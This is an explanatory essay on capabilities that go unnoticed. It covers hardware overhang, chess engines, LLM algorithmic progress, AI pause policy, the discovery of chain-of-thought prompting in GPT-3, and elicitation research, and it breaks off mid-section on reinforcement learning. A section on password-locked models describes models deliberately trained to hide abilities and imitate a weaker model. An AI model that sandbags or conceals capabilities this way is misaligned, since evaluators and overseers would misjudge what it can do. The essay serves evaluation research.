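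Some chemicals, like language models, show what they can do only under particular conditions. Prontosil did nothing to bacteria in a dish because it needed a living body to release the active part. Sulfanilamide's effect depended on what the bacteria were fed, and DDT's on how long the observer waited. Chemists still accept that these substances had their properties all along, because they know what the body contributes. It splits Prontosil, and they can make and test the active part separately. Nobody can yet do the same for most abilities of a language model, so it is harder to say how much of a success came from the model and how much from the prompt or the extra training.

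Models also get far more use than a stored chemical does. Millions of people give a popular model new tasks every day, so they should quickly notice an ability that shows up in ordinary conversation. Abilities that need unusual conditions are more likely to be missed, as sulfanilamide's were. Jacobs and Heidelberger could correctly report that sulfanilamide hadn't killed bacteria in their glassware, even though it was a drug.

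## New algorithms on old computers

Magnesium diboride needed only the right test, and anyone could have run it. An ordinary computer may also have abilities that nobody has discovered, but revealing them takes a program that somebody must first invent. Some writers expect this kind of unused potential, a hardware overhang, to end suddenly, for these reasons:

1. Computers become powerful enough for some capability before anyone knows the method.
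2. The date when someone finds the method depends little on how much computing power people have.
3. Once someone finds it, the method runs at once on all the computers that already exist.

If all of this is true, capability could jump without warning, because outsiders would see little change until the method arrived.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing overhang* cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They imagined that computing kept getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. When somebody finally wrote it, there would be so much cheap computing power that copies could soon outnumber people. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the idea into a wider account of how fast AI might improve:

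rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang keeps recalcitrance low just after the breakthrough, because the owners can improve the system by adding machines that already exist.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, need training before they can be used, but training takes far more computing power than running one copy of the trained model. Suppose a model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to train over 100 days, and one running copy uses 10^14 operations a second. The machines that trained it could then run more than 100,000 copies at the same time.

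The machines for training a new kind of AI may also be ready. Five years passed between the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the release of ChatGPT. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. He thinks a laboratory willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

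### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess is the best-measured case, because programs have played it since the 1950s and Elo ratings put players on a single scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% in games between them.

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 specially made chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke (2020) asked how a modern program would have done on the home computers of the time. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to work out which processors could have examined that many in tournament time.

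Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a computer from 2019. When it was limited to 68 million instructions a second, its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. Intel's 486 chip could run 70 million a second in 1994, so a desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer beat him.

Three years is an underestimate because it comes from comparing a desktop with a supercomputer. According to AI Impacts, the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, 12 years after the 486, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. Hippke estimates the gap at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller on the slower machines of the 386 era, since a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

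The dates could be off by up to two years, and Hippke gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. A more serious problem is that a team in 1994 could perhaps have run Stockfish 8 but probably couldn't have written it, because developers of modern chess programs learned some of what they know by having large computers play huge numbers of games. A program this good therefore probably became feasible later than 1994, even though the hardware was ready.

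### Whether the programs or the computers improved

A new program may beat an old one partly because its developers designed it for faster computers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to test it.

He proposed two matches. One would find the slowest computer on which the new program could still beat the old program running on its original hardware. The other would find how much computing power the old program needed to compete with the new one. Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. Then software has improved 100-fold at the job the old program was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 in the 10,000 comes from adapting to bigger machines.

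Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared old and new chess programs. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, an old program from a once-leading series, so the gap was too large to measure. The gap between two versions of Stockfish was measurable. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. That means better software halved the computing power needed about every 19 months, while the speed of a good desktop doubled about every 32 months.

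Desktops became about eight times faster over those eight years. Giving Stockfish 3 that much more computing power closed 189 points of the rating gap, which was 379 points in a list of many programs and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke therefore attributes 30–50% of the improvement to faster computers and the rest to better software. However, Hippke tested only very fast games, and the 32-fold figure includes any adaptation to bigger machines. Measuring that adaptation separately would require the reverse match with the same two programs.

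*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes more of the improvement to hardware, estimating that computing power explains 49–94% of it in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate in historical data because the two improved together.

Chess may also be a poor guide to other problems, since its programs improved for decades through small, specialised tricks. A commenter on Christiano's post gave Go as a contrast. KataGo, which uses a neural network, can run on a single core of an ordinary processor with almost no searching ahead and still play better than older programs on large clusters. By that measure, the overhang in Go was enormous. Computers from 20 years earlier could have run such a network, but it is implausible that anyone could have trained one on them.

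### Retraining old language models

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy now needs three hours and $73 to train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better training text.

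Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold. If Byrnes is right, a team in 2019 with the methods and text of 2026 could have trained GPT-2 for about $430. However, his breakdown is only a guess that fits the total. The better text might also have been hard to produce in 2019, because developers now use AI to create some of their training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured some of these savings directly. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, the largest amount they used, the newest text cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the two changes gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the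 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate savings.

For small models, then, the unused potential of 2019 lay more in the text than in the algorithms. Patel and Han caution that work on the models still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible. Without that work, long runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or take too long.

### Gains that appear only at scale

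Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an improvement *compute-dependent* if it helps little, or even does harm, with modest computing power but helps a lot with more. If most important improvements are compute-dependent, when an insight is found depends heavily on computing power, and the argument from hardware overhang is much weaker.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most components had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also found that an LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer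 to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

A short calculation shows how a saving can grow like this. Suppose a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls with computing power C as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. The new method reaches the old one's error with a smaller amount of computing, C′, where

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

The saving, C/C′, is then proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If α is three-quarters of β, every 10,000-fold increase in computing makes the saving ten times larger.

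Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured trends to the amounts of computing used in 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had cut the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. Two changes account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a correction to the rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more text. At 10^16 operations, all the improvements together may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only about 20. Someone with a small computer in 2012 would have gained much less than 3,360-fold from the methods of 2023.

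The rule for dividing a training run's computing between model size and training data shows how limited computing power can delay a discovery. Researchers published a flawed version in 2020 and corrected it in 2022. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it took many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that a revolutionary method may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace.

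Their total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimates for the largest models extrapolate across at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing. It also notes that capabilities have improved in the past year without much growth in training computing, which is probably easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated some gains from scale. They counted mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network at a time, as a twofold saving in computing, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold for large models.

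Algorithmic progress can continue despite a shortage of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours under export controls, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Llama 3.1. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

If growing computing power makes good methods easier to notice, a long hardware overhang becomes less likely. But an overhang that did last would end with a larger jump. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would save 3-fold if someone found it today but 100-fold if they found it later, when computers are bigger.

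### A method for one graphics card

Byrnes believes in a much larger overhang. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that a very different kind of AI will replace language models, and guesses that training it or running it at human speed will take about one gaming graphics card. His evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome that specifies the whole brain is rather small. People invented farming, science and computers with that one design, so Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and general way of learning that nobody has yet worked out.

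The brain is good evidence that such a method is possible, but not that a competent team could find it today. If finding it takes decades more neuroscience, the feasibility date hasn't arrived, even though existing computers could run the method. The figure of one graphics card also depends on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs.

One objection is that somebody would already have found anything so valuable, since important problems attract many people and are often solved soon after they become solvable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they could have. He points to exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, and to the Riemann hypothesis, which had no proof when he wrote despite a $1 million prize. A large reward therefore doesn't guarantee a quick answer, but mathematicians may have lacked the tools for a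 proof, in which case the proof wasn't overdue.

Alexander expects the leading laboratories to keep working on language models for as long as more computing power keeps improving them. Far fewer people may therefore be working on a rival approach than the size of the field suggests.

Byrnes's method also seems harder to overlook than the Transformer's advantages were. Researchers may need large experiments to tell a great language-model design from a good one, but if his method needs only a graphics card, thousands of people could afford to test versions of it. The less hardware it needs, the more surprising it is that nobody has found it. Byrnes answers that it is hard to find.

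Even if such a method exists, the first version will probably work badly. Critics of Byrnes expect a crude version to do valuable work on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman one on a graphics card. Developers might also combine early versions with language models. Evolution gives this view some support. It improved brains in small steps, so the parts of the brain's method were presumably useful before the whole was complete. Useful early versions would give the outside world some warning.

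Byrnes replies that nobody would pay much attention to the early versions, because language models can already do so much. By the time the new method could do something language models couldn't, its developers would be nearly finished. He estimates that they would then need at most about 30 person-years of work, and no more than two years, to reach superintelligence. His analogy is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Getting it to play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

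Byrnes also sees support in the history of language models. Apart from the Transformer, he credits better learning algorithms with only about a tenfold saving since 2018, which suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best a new method can do. He admits that this isn't strong evidence. His own account of GPT-2's falling cost includes a further 20-fold saving from better data and engineering, so the first version could be improved a lot. He expects his method to depend much less on data, but nobody can check that until someone builds it.

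### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would make a later jump worse. Chips would keep improving while companies weren't allowed to train larger models, and when the pause ended, they could use all the extra computing power at once.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, so a company that resumed with the same budget would have about 3.7 times as much computing power (1.3^5). That is less than one year's growth before the pause, because Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the computing used to train notable models. The jump could be far larger if companies kept building data centres. The ban would remove one of their main reasons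 to do so, but they might still want more machines to run existing models for customers.

Better methods let developers do more within any limit on computing. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and also restrict research, on the grounds that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would fit under the cap in just over four years. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates that the recent fall has been 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the same capability would fit under the cap in about 13 to 20 months.

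MIRI's rate may be too fast for a world with a cap. It measures how quickly developers catch up with the best models, which they can do partly by training smaller models on the output of larger ones. Under a cap, nobody could legally train new, larger models to copy. Forethought adds that if most algorithmic gains depend on scale, developers limited to small runs would also make slower progress than past trends suggest. The cap would then last longer, and banning research would be less necessary.

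Forethought is more doubtful about holding back algorithms while computing power grows. A proposal called *AI 2040* would let training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. With that much computing power, even a clumsy version of a better method would stand out. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a badly built one might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice. Of these policies, this one seems most likely to build up a large overhang and then lose control of it.

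If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, the overhang is already enormous and a pause in large training runs would barely change it. He expects tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of AI once its method became known. The researchers now looking for that method work with small models and publish freely, so a limit on giant data centres wouldn't stop them.

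## Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

A program can seem less capable than it is because nobody has asked it in the right way. A well-known example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began letting outsiders use it the next month. It was poor at arithmetic and at word problems that take several steps. Two years later, researchers reported that a model from the same family solved most problems of this kind when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

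Users had found that they could prompt GPT-3 to reason step by step by July 2020, and the most striking scores came from versions that OpenAI had trained further. Writers on AI risk often cite step-by-step reasoning as a capability that went unnoticed for about two years in a released model, which overlooks both the early discovery and the further training. Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, dates the discovery to 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

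### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it does a limited amount of calculation before each. If the first word has to be the answer, all the work must fit into one round of calculation. A model that writes down intermediate results can use them in the next round, as a person uses scratch paper.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model was first shown a solved problem about tennis balls. When that problem gave only the answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which was wrong. It reached the correct answer, 9, when the solved problem showed its working, and it wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. To answer directly, the model had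 to subtract and add before writing anything. Writing out the steps let it do one small sum at a time and use the 3 it had already written.

A small improvement in accuracy at each step can make a model much more likely to solve the whole problem. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of a problem with five steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 99% a step, it solves the problem 95% of the time. Gwern suggests that models don't show their working unprompted because they imitate ordinary text, in which people rarely show theirs.

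Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for why written reasoning helps, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It solved 6.4% when it printed a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation but nothing useful to read back. It solved 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the benefit didn't come only from recalling relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation didn't help on these problems either, though it did on simpler ones.

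### What users found in 2020

GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication. In July 2020 users found they could get it to succeed by inventing a character and talking the character through the problem one step at a time. Gwern attributes the discovery to early users of OpenAI's service and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that could run on GPT-3. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely.

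Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes one such attempt in detail. Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers. The model produced a way to divide the task, but Robertson had to correct its explanations and run two separate sessions, one to pick the next number and the other to keep a running total. GPT-3 still made mistakes with large sums. Robertson nearly gave up several times, and a reader who tried something similar got much worse results.

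Another commenter warned that the most widely shared examples would be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done. This doubt was reasonable, because a person who leads a model through a calculation may be supplying the reasoning, and people tend to post their successes.

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* credited these users and tried to remove the need for a human guide. The paper proposed following any question with a general phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." It also explained that a model that must answer at once has nowhere to work through the problem. But its evidence on steps was a handful of examples, and GPT-3 got one of them wrong. Asked to square 3 and then square the result, GPT-3 wrote out some steps and arrived at 27 instead of 81.

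Reynolds and McDonell measured the effect of wording on translation. They had a smaller version of GPT-3 translate French sentences into English and scored the results on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. OpenAI's original wording, without examples, scored 18.7 when they repeated the test. Labelling the two lines "French" and "English" scored 33.3. They concluded that OpenAI's paper had significantly underestimated what GPT-3 could do without examples.

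In late 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues published a paper on "scratchpads", which Wei and colleagues summarise. Their models predicted the output of short computer programs by writing down the result of each line in turn, and could add numbers of up to ten digits. Most of these results relied on further training. Researchers had already trained a model to write out solutions to word problems in 2017, before GPT-3, but the users of 2020 noticed that a general-purpose model could do this without any special training.

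### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2022. They gave each model eight solved problems followed by a new one, and compared showing only the answers to the solved problems with also showing the written steps, which they called a *chain of thought*. In the revised version of the paper, text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, solved 15.6% of the GSM8K problems without the steps and 46.9% with them. Google's largest model, PaLM, went from 17.9% to 56.9%.

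The benefit was limited to large models and hard problems. With step-by-step examples in the prompt, a small version of GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and text-davinci-002 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems that need only one calculation. Writing the examples also took some skill. Two of the researchers could not write any that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote some that worked perfectly. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models".

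*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, published by Kojima, Gu and colleagues in May 2022, did without the solved examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they fed that reasoning back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a definite answer. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. "Let's think step by step" didn't help with questions that call for common sense rather than several steps.

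Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. The phrase Reynolds and McDonell had suggested 15 months earlier scored 72.2%, almost as high as "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, about the same as adding no phrase.

Developers later began training models to reason at length before answering. These models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

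### What the original model gained

The scores people usually quote come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on data up to June 2021, so they can't show what someone could have got GPT-3 to do in the summer of 2020. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model, which OpenAI still offered. The table gives the share of MultiArith problems each version solved.

| Version of GPT-3 | Question alone | Question plus "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples without steps | Eight examples with steps |
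|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2020) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the original GPT-3's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, well below the headline gain of 61 points for text-davinci-002. Giving the original model worked examples that showed the steps raised its accuracy by 36 points. With 600 test problems, gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

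The middle row suggests one reason for the difference. Text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did far better than the original model when told to think in steps, but worse with the solved examples. Some of the later training may therefore have made the ability easier to elicit. It is harder to tell whether that training also added to the ability.

Even at its best, the original 2020 GPT-3 got more than half of these school problems wrong, so it had this capability only in part if a capability has to be reliable. Better methods might have raised its score. PaLM's score on the same test rose from 66.1% to 89.0% when Kojima and colleagues had it attempt each problem 40 times and took the most common answer.

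### Whether the lag was weeks or two years

People discovered the ability within weeks of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had the model before anyone else, so it could have been found somewhat earlier, but no earlier model seems to have had it. Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, released in 2019, from 3.2% to 2.2% on MultiArith. The phrase did little or nothing for several other models with up to 13 billion parameters.

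Recognition took much longer.

| Date | Event | Months since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Users get GPT-3 to work in steps | about 2 |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell propose a general phrase | 9 |
| Late 2021 | Scratchpad paper | about 18 |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues' first version | 20 |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues' paper | 24 |

AI researchers recognised the capability between January and May 2022, 18 to 22 months after its discovery, while GPT-3's keenest users recognised it with hardly any delay. The common claim of a two-year lag is therefore roughly right for recognition by researchers, but it greatly overstates how long discovery took.

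As with many neglected papers, the finding had been written down, but the people who could have built on it either hadn't read it or hadn't seen its importance. Gwern says that several groups later rediscovered the trick. Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, but for how much a model's answers depend on the examples it sees, not for the value of working in steps. The players waited even longer for public credit. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists an article by Reisner, published in The Atlantic in 2026, about how gamers from the forum 4chan "accidentally invented" AI reasoning.

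The delay was partly a wait for better evidence. In 2020 researchers had only selected conversations guided by a human, which a sensible person could have doubted. By 2022 they had scores on hundreds of problems, using fixed prompts. But anyone with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could have run that experiment and shown that its score on MultiArith rose from 8% to 44%. MultiArith dates from 2015, and the eight solved problems in the prompt would have taken an afternoon to write.

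The delay more likely happened because the standard test seemed good enough. Researchers usually showed a model a few example questions with answers but no working, and took its score as a measure of its ability. They therefore attributed a low score to GPT-3 rather than to the test. Jacobs and Heidelberger had made a similar mistake when they judged sulfanilamide by its effect in laboratory glassware.

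### Learning from a user's post

OpenAI learned of another GPT-3 ability, building websites in JavaScript, from a user's tweet after the model's release. During training, the developers had already found other abilities they hadn't expected, such as speaking Italian and writing code in Python. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, later described these discoveries at a conference, according to a news report quoted in Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*.

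Amodei said that developers have to deploy a model "to a million people" before they discover some of what it can do. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers can predict a model's average error at guessing the next word very precisely, but not when it will learn a particular skill such as arithmetic or coding.

A calculation supports his remark about numbers. Suppose each person who uses a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per week of stumbling on a certain ability. A team of 100 testers would then need 1,000 weeks on average, or about 19 years, to find it. Among a million users, about ten would find it every week. Professional testers search more cleverly than this calculation assumes, but they still can't try everything a million people will think of.

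Having many users helps less if those who find an ability don't tell anyone. People had good reason to show off a website that GPT-3 had built. At the same conference, Amodei worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. A user who discovered such an ability might well prefer to keep it secret.

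## Revealing a capability or creating one

To say how long people overlooked a model's ability, we need to know when the model first had it. This is hard to establish because enough training can teach a neural network almost anything. Suppose a company releases a model in January that fails at a certain kind of problem, and an outsider trains it further until it succeeds in December. People overlooked the ability for eleven months only if the model already had it in January, rather than gaining it from the extra training.

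GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning raised the same doubt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed the general problem as unsolved. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

### Whether the model would succeed if it "tried"

A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano, because she would succeed if she woke up and tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this view of ability to machines, proposing that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

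Testers can't directly observe whether a language model is trying, so in practice they give it a clear instruction and see how it responds. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back advice from people who only wanted support. Adding one instruction, not to advise unless asked, clearly improved GPT-5's restraint and made little difference to GPT-4.1. One sentence could hardly have taught GPT-5 to hold back, so it must already have had the ability and not used it.

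A long prompt could supply the ability it is meant to test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore count only "reasonable" prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Asking a model to act as a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't.

A model's failure on a clear request is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, as with GPT-3's failures on plainly worded arithmetic problems. Testers then have to try further training, which may create the ability they are looking for.

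### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers usually don't know the full extent of what a model can do, so they can't check whether an elicitation method works. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

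The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and came from DeepSeek and Mistral. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On all but the exam questions, the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

Training on correct answers recovered most of the hidden performance. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice exam took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on answers in one subject also unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. This is good evidence that the training revealed an ability, since a model can't learn one subject from a few hundred answers in another.

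Poor examples worked less well. When the example answers came from Llama 7B, an older model that made many mistakes, the locked models did better than it did but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. When the task was explaining mistakes in code, the locked models never quite reached their hidden level, even with good examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In one version they collected 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but did much worse in maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B produced so few correct solutions that there was almost nothing to reward.

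The locked abilities may have been easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of the models to do well at these tasks before locking them. In a separate test with tiny models, those with a lock built in from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The experiments also show only when a method misses an ability, not when it creates one, because all the locked models already had the ability.

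### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied small image models in which a capability was hidden without anyone deliberately locking it. They trained the models to draw circles from a description of their colour and size. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, but never small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to learn that colour and size can vary separately.

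With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps (updates to the weights), and others never did. When the researchers exaggerated the blue in the prompt, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Strengthening the signal for blue inside the model worked from the same point. The ability was therefore present at least 2,000 or so steps before ordinary prompts revealed it.

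The exaggerated prompt can't explain the success by itself, because it failed before about 6,000 training steps. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that reads the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With that part, versions from about the same point onward succeeded. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

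The gap was much longer in a test with photographs of faces. The model's training included no women wearing hats, and ordinary prompts never produced them in the first 2 million training steps. Changing the signals inside the model produced them from about 500,000 steps.

In these models, an ability can begin at a fairly definite point in training. But the researchers knew exactly what to look for and had saved copies of the model throughout training. They suspect that other generative models behave the same way, though they tested only simple concepts, mostly in pictures 32 pixels wide.

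### How little training is enough

If a tiny amount of training greatly improves a model, most of the ability must have been there already. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tested how few parameters they needed to train to get such an improvement. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model before further training and the same model after training all its parameters. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap.

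At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of print. That is too little to hold a course in science or arithmetic, so the part of the improvement that came from 100 parameters must have relied almost entirely on what was already in the model. A change to many more parameters doesn't show that training created the capability, because training may change a million parameters when 100 would have been enough.

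Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs instead of counting parameters. Their measure starts from the model's *loss*, which shows how badly it predicted the right answer. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/16, the loss is 4 bits. For n training examples,

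excess description length = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (the finished model's average loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits and finish with a loss of 1 bit. The first reaches 1 bit after one example, so its excess description length is 3 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 2.5 bits, which is 1.5 bits above its final level, so its excess is about 1,500 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both models, but the first probably needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn it.

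The measure passes two checks. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, leaving nothing to learn, it fell to nearly zero. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, the model needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of language models, reports that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance.

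A small number of bits could still reflect something trivial, such as learning the expected format. A model may know the answers but lose marks because it doesn't write "The answer is" before them, and it can learn to do so from an example or two. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between models are fair only if the procedure is the same.

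The measure covers only training on examples with known answers. It doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, where researchers disagree most about whether training creates abilities.

### Reasoning models and repeated attempts

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Many people believed this taught the models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

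If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 2% when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 46.

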